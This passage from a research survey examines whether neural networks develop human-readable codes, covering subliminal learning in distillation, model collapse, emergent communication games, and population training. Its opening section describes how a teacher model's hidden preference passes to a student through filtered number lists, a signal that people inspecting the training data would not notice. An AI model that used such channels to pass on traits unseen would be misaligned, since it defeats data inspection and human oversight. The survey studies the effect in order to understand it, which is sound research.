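Szablewski and colleagues used different architectures to avoid subliminal learning, a phenomenon that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Subliminal learning shows how little the training outputs determine about the rest of a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). A language model receives an instruction saying that it loves cats, and then continues lists of random numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers. A copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists. The copy then becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked about its favourite animal.

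Many settings of the weights would reproduce the numbers, and most of them presumably have nothing to do with cats. The shared starting point helps explain why training finds one that does. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change to its weights, εΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1 and ε is the size of the change. If training on the numbers changes the student's weights by δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

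|δ − εΔ|² − |εΔ|² = |δ|² − 2ε(δ · Δ)

This is negative whenever δ is small enough and points even slightly in the direction of Δ. The student then moves towards the teacher as a whole, including its preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out this argument, which assumes that the teacher was also produced by a change in weights, whereas an instruction changes only the input.

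Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the similarity between teacher and student matters, using teachers whose weights had been changed. When both were copies of the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any comparison student. The probability of naming it typically rose by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, only 14% of students did so, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. A shared starting point therefore helps a lot but isn't necessary.

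Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, and that it mostly vanished if the model's standard instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect after training all the weights of a different model.

Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals, and in the Pythia models this preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect. Much of the signal was therefore in the frequencies of the numbers. A person reading the training data could have counted them without realizing that they had anything to do with cats.

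Developers could constrain the student's internals directly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes adding a loss term that aligns the student's circuits with the teacher's, and reports better performance than distillation from outputs alone. This would preserve legibility if the teacher were already legible, but a student aligned with an unreadable teacher would be unreadable too.

### Copies of copies

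Generative models can also train on text or pictures produced by their predecessors. In the simplest version, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) sets out, the first model learns from real data and every later model learns only from the previous model's output. According to *Anchored or Drifting* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that such a chain leads to model collapse, in which rare cases disappear and the models drift towards a degenerate version of the original.

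For example, suppose something appears once in every 1,000 real examples, and each model trains on 1,000 examples and reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance that it is missing from the first model's sample is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If it does appear there, it can still drop out of a later sample, and no later model can then recover it. The chance that it has disappeared after ten generations is about 84%.

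As in the human chains that ended with a few vague words, the learner has no task that requires it to keep distinctions. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, a 2024 analysis of language model collapse, calls the end point total collapse, where the model has lost all information about the original data. Such a model might well be easy to describe, but only because it has lost that information.

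*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that model output inevitably becomes less varied when synthetic data completely replaces real data in each generation, however large the model. It also cites an argument that languages with little written material could be affected earlier and more severely.

According to *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026), several studies found that accumulating real and synthetic data across generations prevents complete collapse. Real data can restore a rare case that the previous model left out, but it doesn't reward a code for keeping meanings distinct, as the game in Ren and colleagues' chain does.

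## Two agents and a narrow channel

In the game that kept meanings distinct in Ren and colleagues' chain, a listener uses a speaker's message to pick out an object. This is a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The symbols in a Lewis game mean nothing at first, and the players do well only if they settle on a code. In some versions, the listener has to reconstruct the object instead of choosing it from several candidates.

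In the experiments below, the same two networks usually play together throughout, so any pressure towards a readable code must come from the game or the networks. The obvious candidate is a channel bottleneck, a limit on how many symbols or how much information can pass between two agents or two parts of a network. A speaker with too few symbols to give every object its own name might have to combine them.

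### Training through a channel that blocks gradients

If the speaker could send a list of continuous numbers, the message would be another layer of activations. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that the two agents would then form a single network, which gradient descent could train all at once. Discrete symbols prevent this because a tiny change to the speaker's weights usually leaves the chosen symbol the same and occasionally switches it to another, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

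A common solution is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The speaker gives each possible message a probability, and the program draws one at random. After the game, it shifts the speaker's weights in the direction

R · ∇ ln π(m)

where R is the reward, π(m) is the probability the speaker gave to the message m that it sent, and ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. Messages that earned a reward become more likely, and messages that earned a penalty become less likely. Any single shift may be misleading, but the average over all messages is right:

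Σ π(m) R(m) ∇ ln π(m) = Σ R(m) ∇π(m) = ∇ Σ π(m) R(m)

The first step works because ∇ ln π equals ∇π divided by π, and the last expression is the gradient of the average reward. In a reconstruction game, the listener can still learn by ordinary gradient descent, because the program can compare the listener's answer directly with the object. Another option is to replace the symbols with continuous approximations during training.

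### Cutting vocabulary and memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, showed how much the channel can matter. They used the game of two single-symbol questions and replies that Cogswell and colleagues later combined with replacement, in which a questioner has to find out two properties of an object that only the answerer sees. There were 64 objects, with four colours, four shapes and four styles. The networks trained on 80% of the objects and reached perfect accuracy on them in all three versions of the game, but differed greatly on the rest:

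| Question symbols | Reply symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Both properties right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two replies as a code name for the object. A red filled triangle had at least two such names, "14, 31" and "40, 1".

The networks didn't give each colour, shape and style its own reply symbol, although twelve symbols would have been enough. The questioner's first symbol indicated which pair of properties it needed, and the answerer replied with one of 16 two-symbol labels, in which the second symbol meant nothing without the first. Only the last version produced a code a person could read. In that code, the question "X" asked for the colour, and the reply "1" to it always meant blue.

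In the last version, two replies from four symbols can take 16 forms, exactly as many as there are combinations of colour and shape, so the replies can't convey anything else. The reply to "X" has to help identify colour and shape in one task, and colour and style in another. Without memory, the answerer can't tell these tasks apart, so it gives the same reply in both, and that reply can depend only on the colour. A code that never fails therefore has to be compositional. Choosing restrictions that rule out every other code requires knowing in advance how many properties and values there are.

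### Bits against memory

A narrow channel can also work against a compositional code. Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, explain why with five shapes and five colours. Giving each of the 25 combinations its own code name takes 5 bits, which allow 32 messages. A compositional code takes 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour, but it has only ten entries to remember, compared with 25 for the list of code names.

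Compositional codes can therefore need more bandwidth but less memory. This conflict didn't arise in Kottur and colleagues' game because four values fill 2 bits exactly, so the compositional code was also the most compact.

Resnick and colleagues expected compositional codes to appear in a middle range, where the channel is wide enough for separate parts and the network is large enough to learn the rules but too small to memorise every example. They tested this with a million objects, each with six properties that could take ten values. Telling all the objects apart takes 20 bits, and giving each property its own bits takes 24. They varied the channel from 19 to 25 bits and the networks from about 72,000 to 1.5 million weights.

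No network succeeded with 20 bits or fewer. Larger networks could solve the task with slightly fewer than 24 bits, but only by using some bits for more than one property, which made their codes less readable. With 24 bits, the best runs produced perfectly compositional codes even in small networks, although the small networks failed more often.

The upper limit did not appear. One network with 971,400 weights memorised its training examples, scoring 100% on those and 0% on new ones, but even larger networks generally didn't. Resnick and colleagues suggest that their networks may still have been too small to memorise so many examples, or that this type of network tends towards compositional codes. Some later papers, including *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), treat both limits as established.

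### Codes that generalize but can't be read

Kottur and colleagues took success on new objects as a sign of a compositional code. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this assumption in the experiments introduced in the first section and found that compositionality scores rarely correlated with generalization.

The number of possible objects did predict generalization. When two properties had ten values each (100 objects), the networks got every new combination wrong, but with 100 values each, they got nearly all of them right. The variety of pairings also mattered. When Chaabouni and colleagues drew 10,000 objects from sets of 10,000, 19,600 and 40,000 possible ones, accuracy on new combinations was 92.7%, 66.7% and 22.8%, respectively. In the smallest set, each value appeared with many more values of the other property.

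This casts doubt on the conclusion of Kottur and colleagues' experiment, because 64 objects may have been too few. In Chaabouni and colleagues' larger games, networks failed to learn even the training objects unless there were several times as many possible messages as objects, and extra capacity did not hurt generalization. But wider channels went with lower topographic similarity and lower bag-of-symbols disentanglement, a measure that is high when each symbol carries information about only one property, wherever it appears in the message. Chaabouni and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the measures, but it could also mean that codes become harder to read when the channel has spare capacity.

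One successful code in Chaabouni and colleagues' experiments was so hard to read that a dictionary of its individual letters would be almost useless. Its messages used three letters to describe two properties, each with 100 possible values. The code worked for over 99% of new combinations, but its positional disentanglement was only 0.05. When the researchers kept one letter of each message and shuffled the other two among the messages, the listener identified either property at most 8% of the time. When they shuffled only one letter, the listener got both properties right for at most 8% of objects.

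Compositional codes did have an advantage with new learners. Chaabouni and colleagues froze the weights of speakers whose codes generalised well and trained new listeners from scratch. For codes with three-letter messages, the correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for listeners like the originals, 0.71 for listeners with a tenth as many hidden units and 0.35 for listeners with a different architecture. With 12-letter messages, the correlations were weaker or absent. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that a compositional code might arise by chance and then spread because new learners pick it up easily. This fits the experiments with chains, where replacing learners favoured structured codes.

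### Why a network can be indifferent to rotation

Even the advantage with new learners depends on the task. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, wrote the speaker's language by hand and trained only the listener. Each object had two properties with 31 possible values. The compositional language used the two values as its two symbols, while the entangled language used their difference and their sum, modulo 31. An object with the values 5 and 3 was "5, 3" in the first language and "2, 8" in the second. The entangled language extends the "red circle or blue square" grouping from two values to 31, and each of its symbols gives no information about either property on its own.

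The listeners had three different tasks. The table shows how many passes through the training data one type of listener needed to learn its examples perfectly, followed by its accuracy on new objects:

| What the listener had to return | Compositional language | Entangled language |
|---|---|---|
| The two values | 5.3 passes, 97% | 20.1 passes, 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 20.1 passes, 6% | 5.5 passes, 97% |
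| Other mixtures of the two | 30.0 passes, 0% | 26.6 passes, 0% |

The listener did well when each symbol already contained one of the answers it had to give, whether or not the symbols matched the original properties.

In a second experiment, the objects were points inside a circle. One language gave a point's horizontal and vertical position, each rounded to one of 100 steps. The other rotated the axes by 45 degrees first. The listener always had to return the original position, and it learned about equally fast and accurately from both languages.

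In the rotated language, the point (0.5, 0.3) becomes (0.5 − 0.3)/√2 and (0.5 + 0.3)/√2, or about 0.14 and 0.57. A person with a separate dictionary for each symbol can't read this message, because each number mixes horizontal and vertical position. But adding the two numbers and dividing by √2 gives back 0.5, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives back 0.3. The last layer of a typical network already multiplies and adds, so it can undo the rotation without extra computation.

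The same holds for any number of dimensions. Suppose the last layer turns a list of activations h into the answer Wh, where W is its table of weights. If a rotation R changes the activations to Rh, the weights WR⁻¹ give WR⁻¹Rh, which equals Wh. The new weights have the same overall size as the old ones, so weight decay doesn't favour either version. With two symbols, a person could find the angle and undo the rotation by hand, but in a layer with 1,000 neurons, a rotation has 499,500 independent angles.

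Mixing does matter in some cases. The circular sums in the first experiment also mix two properties, but a linear layer can't undo the jump from 30 back to 0, and the listeners struggled with them. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it changes what the network computes.

Kharitonov and Baroni wonder whether researchers should aim directly for codes that are quick to learn and that generalise, instead of aiming for compositionality. They suspect that the emphasis on compositionality reflects a human-centred bias. That criticism is reasonable if the aim is performance, but it applies less to legibility, which is itself a human-centred aim.

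### Tests that need reusable parts

In *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, Auersperger and Pecina (2022) accept that a compositional code has an advantage only relative to a task. But they argue that in real life the same underlying factors recur and matter for many tasks, which is why languages have a word for water but none for "water and the wind is blowing".

Auersperger and Pecina also argue that Chaabouni and colleagues' test was too easy, because when researchers hold back a random tenth of all combinations, the networks have still seen each value with about 90% of its possible partners. They used the same game with two properties of 100 values, but let one value, 0, appear in only three training examples. They then tested the networks on all other combinations containing 0.

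Networks like those of Chaabouni and colleagues scored 91% on ordinary new combinations and 0% on those with the rare value. Networks of a different design, which Auersperger and Pecina chose because it had done well on similar tests, scored 98% and 42%. These networks also had much higher positional disentanglement on average, at 0.71 instead of 0.32. Every run that did well with the rare value had high positional disentanglement or topographic similarity, but some runs that scored high on these measures still failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary for good generalization but not sufficient, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues had found its strictest form sufficient but not necessary.

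The two results can be reconciled. A tangled code can cope with new combinations if the network has seen each value in many contexts, while a value that it has seen only three times probably needs a symbol that works the same way everywhere. But the evidence doesn't establish that compositionality is necessary, because the new design might have raised both the compositionality scores and the accuracy without one causing the other. When Auersperger and Pecina trained the original kind of listener on a perfectly regular handmade code, it still got only 44% of the combinations with the rare value right. With 100 hidden units instead of 500, it got 81%, which fits the idea that limited capacity can discourage memorisation.

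Better evidence that networks benefit from structure comes from *What makes a language easy to deep-learn?*, mentioned in the section on neural chains. It used ten languages that groups of people had invented to label four shapes moving in different directions. Their structure scores ranged from 0.09, for a language with almost no structure, to 0.85, for a highly regular one. The experiment trained 100 recurrent networks on each language, gave the same examples to the language model GPT-3.5, and compared both with 100 people who had learned the languages earlier.

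The recurrent networks eventually memorised all the languages well. As training went on, the structured languages' advantage in memorisation shrank, but their advantage on new scenes grew. The networks' labels for new scenes also became more like people's labels as structure increased. For one unfamiliar scene in a fairly structured language, a person and GPT-3.5 both produced "muif-i", and a recurrent network produced "muif-a". For an unfamiliar scene in the least structured language, the three answers were "kokoke", "tik-tik" and "seefe".

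This matters for legibility because it means a person who has learned a structured language can often predict what a network will call something new. It doesn't show that networks would invent such a language themselves, since people invented all ten languages.

### Learning the parts first

A recent method gets much more readable codes by changing what the speaker has to describe. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, short for "composition through decomposition", train a speaker and a listener in two steps, using a codebook of learned vectors:

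1. **Decompose.** The speaker sees several objects that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages their encodings and sends the closest entry in the codebook. The listener has to find an object with the same property.
2. **Compose.** The speaker describes combinations of properties by sending several entries at once.

The table shows accuracy on combinations that never appeared in training. The number in brackets measures how well the messages fit a one-to-one dictionary between codebook entries and properties, where 1 is a perfect fit.

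| Objects | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of five properties | 25% (0.25) | 100% (1.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 26% (0.47) | 81% (1.00) | 99% (1.00) |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% (0.58) | 89% (0.96) | 81% (0.95) |
| QR codes | 98% (0.17) | 48% (0.52) | 95% (0.17) |

For the first three kinds of object, learning the parts first made the code more readable and the networks more accurate. Learning the parts was often enough on its own, and further training made the networks slightly worse at describing pairs of digits.

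The QR codes encoded the same lists of five properties as the first dataset, but no visible part of the image corresponded to a property. On these images, the networks did best without the first step, using a code that no simple dictionary could explain. On photographs of everyday objects, the method produced codes that were less compositional than those for the simpler pictures.

Showing the speaker more than one object in the first step was essential for compositionality. With a single object, the speaker could send any message that identified it. When Carmeli and colleagues reduced the number of objects from two to one for the lists of properties, accuracy barely fell, but the compositionality scores dropped almost to chance.

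The results also depend on the choice of score. The code for the lists of properties had a perfect dictionary but a positional disentanglement of only 0.05, because its symbols could appear in any order. On bag-of-symbols disentanglement, which ignores order, it scored 0.98.

The method needs a lot of human input. Someone has to list the properties and group the training examples by the ones they share. Carmeli and colleagues also gave the codebook one entry per property value and set the length of each message to match the number of properties it had to convey. The networks still had to work out what the examples in each predefined group had in common.

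### What a readable message leaves out

In a simple Lewis game with a fixed message length, the message is the listener's only information about the speaker's object. A person who can read the message knows exactly what information passes from one network to the other. They can also replace a symbol and check whether the listener's answer changes as expected. If the two networks are halves of a larger one, the message is a layer of the larger network that this person can read.

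The layers on either side of the channel can remain as hard to interpret as those in any other network. In Kharitonov and Baroni's experiments, the message "5, 3" was the same whether the listener had to return the two values or their difference and sum, so a reader couldn't tell from the message what the listener did with it.

In more complicated games, some of the information may not be in the symbols. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that communicated through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of which symbols they sent. In the second version of Kottur and colleagues' game, the answerer's memory of the round changed what its symbols meant, so a person would also have needed to know its hidden state to interpret them.

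People can also misread a message that seems clear. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a game in which both networks saw two photographs, say of a dog and a car, and the speaker sent one symbol to indicate which was the target. The photographs showed about 500 kinds of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found that networks trained this way could communicate about patches of random noise nearly as well as about photographs. The symbols probably reflected comparisons of simple visual properties, perhaps which picture was brighter in a certain area. Someone who had only matched symbols to photographs could have wrongly concluded that the symbols stood for kinds of object, such as "dog".

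## Populations of communicating agents

Two networks that communicate only with each other can settle on any code that works for that pair, however odd. If a speaker has many listeners, using a quirk that only one of them can decode should reduce the speaker's reward with all the others. Training in a large population might therefore lead to a more general code, and perhaps a more readable one.

The idea comes from research on people. Languages with more speakers tend to have simpler grammars, and *Larger communities create more systematic languages* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019) tested in the laboratory whether group size could be the cause. People in groups of four or eight invented words for moving shapes over several hours, changing partners every round. In one group, "wowo-ik" meant that a certain shape was moving up and to the right, and "wowo-ii" that it was moving straight up,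 according to the news report *The size of a community influences the complexity of its language*. The groups of eight developed more systematic languages. The groups of four varied a lot, and some never developed a systematic grammar, according to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Community size matters when people create a new language*.

The usual explanation is the strain on memory described earlier, which grows with the group. If everyone has private words for 20 things, each member of a group of four has to learn 60 new words, and each member of a group of eight 140. But Galke, Ram and Raviv point out in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) that neural networks usually have enough capacity to memorise every partner's private code, so they may never be subject to this pressure.

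### Adding agents changes little

Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Population Heterogeneity in Emergent Communication*, tested this with populations of up to 20 speakers and 20 listeners. In each round, a random speaker described an object to a random listener, which had to reconstruct the object. Each object had four properties with four possible values each, and messages had up to ten symbols from an alphabet of 20. All agents had the same design and learned at the same rate.

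Larger populations did not develop more compositional codes. Population size had a correlation of −0.15 with topographic similarity and −0.14 with accuracy on new objects, and neither was significant. As the population grew, the speakers' codes became less alike and each speaker used more synonyms.

Realistic pictures gave much the same result. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, had listeners pick the right photograph out of 1,024, using either photographs of celebrities' faces or the varied pictures in ImageNet. Ten pairs take about as much computing to train together as separately, so the researchers also compared the populations with the best of ten separate pairs. The table shows accuracy on new pictures:

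| Training | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs, mixed | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs, mixed | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, mixed, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

In the last row, training regularly paused while some speakers copied the most successful speaker in their group. This raised accuracy on both datasets, though the best separate pair was still more accurate on ImageNet. Letting the listeners vote on the answer added another 0.2 to 0.3 points. As in Chaabouni's earlier experiments, accuracy was only weakly related to how readable the codes were. Among single pairs, its correlations with topographic similarity were 0.09 and 0.08.

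### Listeners that learn every private code

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, worked out why size matters so little. Suppose every speaker plays with every listener, and the listeners have enough capacity to learn the best possible guesses. Write πᵢ(m|x) for the probability that speaker i sends message m for object x, and p(x) for how often x appears. A listener doesn't know who sent the message, so its best estimate of the probability that the object was x is

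Σᵢ πᵢ(m|x) p(x) / Σ_y Σᵢ πᵢ(m|y) p(y)

Every listener treats the speakers as one combined speaker that picks a code at random each time. Training then maximises the combined speaker's reward, which is the same kind of problem a single pair faces, whether the population has two speakers or 200.

This formula does not require the speakers to agree. One can call a blue circle "aa" while another calls it "kq", provided no speaker uses either message for something else. One of Michel and colleagues' games had 10,000 objects and about ten trillion possible messages, so 20 speakers with entirely separate codes would need only 200,000 messages.

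A theorem in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) seems to contradict this. It shows that when three or more agents all cooperate almost perfectly, their languages can't be arbitrarily different. But the proof assumes that two agents do worse together the more one agent's language differs from the language the other can work with. A listener that has memorised everybody's code violates this assumption.

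Even if agents agree on a code, it may not be a sensible one. *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language* (2021) suggests that, with enough capacity and training, the members of a fixed population gradually lose their initial differences and all adapt to the same ad hoc conventions.

### Fast speakers and slow listeners

Rita and colleagues suspected that their populations were too uniform, so they first varied how fast the agents learned. They did this by updating each agent's weights after a game with a set probability, between 1% and 100%. In populations of two speakers and two listeners, the absolute speeds hardly mattered, but topographic similarity and accuracy on new objects tended to rise as the speakers learned faster relative to the listeners (correlations of 0.63 and 0.34, respectively).

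If the listeners learn much faster than the speakers, they learn the speakers' current code before it changes again. The speakers can then earn the full reward with any code that gives every object its own message, including a completely holistic one.

If the speakers learn much faster than the listeners, the listeners hardly change while the speakers learn. For each object, only a few messages work well with such a listener, and both speakers tend to find the same ones. This explains why their codes become consistent and similar to each other, but not why they become compositional. Rita and colleagues' hypothesis for compositionality is that a slow listener stays a beginner for a long time, which would put the same pressure on speakers as Li and Bowling's replacement of listeners.

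Learning speed may also be a hidden factor in other experiments. When speakers had larger networks than listeners, the effect was similar but weaker, and larger networks learned faster. Speakers with 512 hidden units needed about 100 batches of examples to learn a trained listener's code, while those with 32 needed about 900.

When Rita and colleagues then gave every agent its own randomly chosen speed, larger populations did help. Going from two speakers to 20 raised topographic similarity by 22% on average and halved its variation between runs. The speakers' codes also became much more alike. Accuracy on new objects stayed about the same, though it rose by about 10% from two speakers to ten in a separate comparison with more extreme differences in speed.

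A larger population is more likely to include an unusually slow listener. If one listener in 20 is slow enough to matter, a population with two listeners has a 10% chance of including one, and a population with 20 has a 64% chance. The average speed also varies less between large populations, which would explain why the results are more consistent.

The effect is still modest. The correlation between population size and topographic similarity was 0.21, and when learning speeds varied half as much, increasing population size helped very little. Two speakers and two listeners with well-chosen speeds also scored higher than any of the large mixed populations. For a developer who wants a more compositional code, adjusting two learning speeds takes much less compute than training 40 networks.

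### One teacher for each listener

Michel and colleagues treated each speaker and one listener as a single agent, because people both speak and listen. In their method, called partitioning, speakers still earned rewards from other agents' listeners, but each listener learned only from its own speaker's messages.

A partitioned listener can't memorise other agents' codes. A speaker therefore earns rewards from another agent's listener only to the extent that the two agents' codes agree, so training now favours a code shared across the population.

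The researchers first placed 20 agents in a ring and let each one play only with its two neighbours and itself. They then tested pairs that had never met:

| Objects and training | Accuracy with familiar partners | Accuracy with new partners |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 97.1% | 5.4% |
| ImageNet, partitioned | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Lists of properties, standard | 99.9% | 7.8% |
| Lists of properties, partitioned | 99.8% | 40.4% |

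Standard training produced private codes that stopped working between agents two places apart on the ring. Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, had also found that poorly connected populations form local dialects. With partitioning, even agents on opposite sides of the ring could communicate about ImageNet pictures.

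In populations where everyone played with everyone, partitioning also restored the effect of group size. Topographic similarity was about 0.30 for both three and 20 agents with standard training, but with partitioning it was about 0.10 higher for 20 agents than for five. Similarity dropped when listeners learned from other speakers even a tenth as often as in standard training, and it kept falling as they did so more often. Accuracy stayed above 99% throughout, and partitioning slowed training by only about 5%.

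This is a better result than the one with varied speeds, because the change is simple and needs almost no extra resources. But even after a gain of 0.10, the scores are far below the near-perfect ones in Ren and colleagues' chains, and nobody tried to read the codes.

### Inside the agents

Most of these experiments scored only the messages. In *Shaping representation through communication*, Tieleman, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) studied a hidden layer instead. They used autoencoders, networks in which an encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder reconstructs the picture from that list. The list serves as the "message" and is an ordinary layer of continuous activations. An encoder normally trains with a single decoder, but the researchers built communities of up to 32 encoders and 32 decoders and paired one of each at random at every training step.

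Larger communities reconstructed the pictures less accurately, but a linear classifier could identify what the pictures showed slightly better from their codes. On handwritten digits, the improvement mostly grew with community size. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, it levelled off at between two and four encoders. The codes also matched human judgements slightly better as communities grew. The researchers measured this by comparing the similarities between 68 concepts in the codes with their similarities in a list of attributes that people had written down, such as "has whiskers". Separately trained autoencoders did not show the same gains, so the gains came from having several partners and not merely from having more networks.

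Tieleman and colleagues also found that the encoders were getting around the pressure. They trained a classifier to guess which encoder had produced a code. On the photographs, it was right every time, even with 16 encoders. The decoders could therefore tell the encoders apart and treat each one differently, much as listeners can learn every speaker's private code. On handwritten digits, the classifier's accuracy fell from 84% with two encoders to 9% with 16, close to the 6% expected by chance. The researchers then added a loss term that penalised recognisable codes.

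Another small experiment tested whether such layers are useful elsewhere. Fitzgerald (2019), in *To Populate Is To Regulate*, trained agents to communicate about pictures of coloured shapes, froze the layers that processed the pictures, and replaced the agents' language parts with untrained ones. Layers from populations of six and ten agents helped new pairs learn faster than layers from a single pair did, but layers from six agents helped more than layers from ten. The results are averages over only four test pairs, and they concern reuse rather than legibility.

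Networks can also agree with each other without representing things as people do. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents could communicate about random noise. In *How agents see things* (2018), they reported that the two agents' internal representations of the pictures matched almost perfectly but didn't capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown.

### Hidden physics in video

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026), several agents watch different parts of one scene and send messages about it to a receiver. The scenes are 300 computer-generated videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing. The ball's friction affects how fast it slides, and its elasticity affects how high it bounces. Each property has five possible values, which the senders never see. The receiver gets messages about two videos and has to decide which ball is more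 elastic and which has more friction.

An "agent" here is a sender with its own small encoder and its own message. The basic version has two agents, one for each video. Each processes eight frames using DINOv2, a frozen vision model, and sends two symbols from an alphabet of five. In the four-agent version, four agents split each video's eight frames. Each sees two frames and sends two symbols, so the receiver gets eight symbols per video.

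Every sender had to work with three receivers at once, and the program replaced all three with untrained ones every 40 passes through the data. Kaszyński counted a run as compositional if positional disentanglement exceeded 0.4, and tested accuracy on combinations of friction and elasticity that were missing from the training data:

| Senders per video | Symbols per video | Receiver resets | Compositional runs | Both answers right |
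|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No | 20% | 77.7% |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 43 of 80 | 77.7% |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 7 of 20 | 87.1% |
| 3 | 6 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 98.1% |
| 4 | 8 | Yes | 80 of 80 | 98.3% |
| 4, random frames | 8 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 97.3% |

The resets more than doubled the share of compositional runs but didn't improve accuracy. Kaszyński reports 79.3% for the basic version with resets, but this is the average of only the 43 compositional runs. The other 37 averaged 75.9%, and the average over all 80 is 77.7%, the same as without resets.

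A threshold of 0.4 is also lenient. The second code for the four objects in the first section would pass with a score of 0.5, even though one of its two letters means nothing on its own. The leniency matters less for the four observers, whose average score was 0.999.

The receivers' learning rate was three times the senders', although Rita and colleagues' results suggest that senders should learn faster than receivers. Perhaps the resets made up for this by erasing what the receivers had learned.

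### Own slots for each observer

Kaszyński concludes that the structure comes from having several agents, not from longer messages or the way the video is divided. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table.

Only 35% of runs with the four-symbol single sender were compositional, so a longer message alone doesn't seem to help. This sender was meant to have the same bandwidth as the four observers, but it has much less. It can send 625 different messages, while the four observers send eight symbols between them, which allows 390,625. Even the three observers send six symbols between them.

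Much of the separation may come from how the frames are divided among the observers. An observer whose two frames show only the slide has little to report except friction, so both of its symbols will stand for friction. Kaszyński found this kind of specialisation in a similar experiment with the ramp. The first observer saw the ball before it moved and sent nothing useful, while the others specialised in friction or elasticity. A single sender sees everything, so it has to learn to separate the two properties.

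The test with random frames was supposed to rule this out, and it does show that the observers don't need consecutive frames. But each observer still sees only a quarter of the video, and if it gets the same two frames every time, those frames may reveal one property much better than the other. Separating the explanations would require a single sender with eight symbols, and four observers that each watch the whole video.

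Having four encoders probably also contributes to the four observers' accuracy. A network that compared the two videos directly, without messages, got only about 90% right, so a better code alone can't explain the increase to 98.3%.

Four observers do not always produce a compositional code. In a second set of videos, two identical-looking balls collide, and the hidden properties are elasticity and the ratio of the balls' masses. Four observers using a larger version of DINOv2 produced compositional codes in 13 of 20 runs, with an average score of 0.53. With V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video, all 20 runs produced compositional codes, and accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 74.6% for DINOv2.

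### Erasing one symbol

Kaszyński changed part of a message to see what happened, a test that few of these studies attempt. The test used a sender from the basic version with a fairly compositional code, whose first symbol mostly stood for elasticity and whose second mostly stood for friction. With the sender frozen, a new receiver learned to answer a different question, whether ball A's elasticity is greater than ball B's friction. It was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% when a new sender learned the task from scratch and 87.5% when that new sender could send only a single symbol from a large alphabet.

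Someone who had read the code correctly would predict that only two of the four symbols matter for this question. Erasing them one at a time gave these results:

| Erased symbol | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Ball A, elasticity | 14.7 |
| Ball A, friction | 0.4 |
| Ball B, elasticity | 2.9 |
| Ball B, friction | 15.2 |

This comes close to the definition of legibility used here, since the label on each symbol correctly predicted the effect of removing it. But the result comes from one selected sender, and the symbols are harder to interpret than it suggests. Kaszyński trained a network to infer a ball's elasticity from a single message by another, even more compositional sender, and the network was right only 23% of the time, barely above the chance rate of 20%. Kaszyński takes this to mean that the messages encode comparisons rather than values. But a sender sees only one ball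 and has nothing to compare it with, so the failure remains puzzling.

How well the method works also depends on the task. In another game, a sender saw a CIFAR-100 photograph and a receiver had to pick the matching category from five. The agents scored 27.5% on new categories, compared with 20% for guessing and 50.2% for comparing the vision model's features directly. They had apparently memorised a code name for each training category. When they had to compare the brightness and saturation of the same photographs, they got both right 75.9% of the time. A separate symbol for brightness is useful across all kinds of pictures, whereas a code name for "whale" doesn't help with a new category. With six visual properties instead of two, however, the observers hardly specialised.

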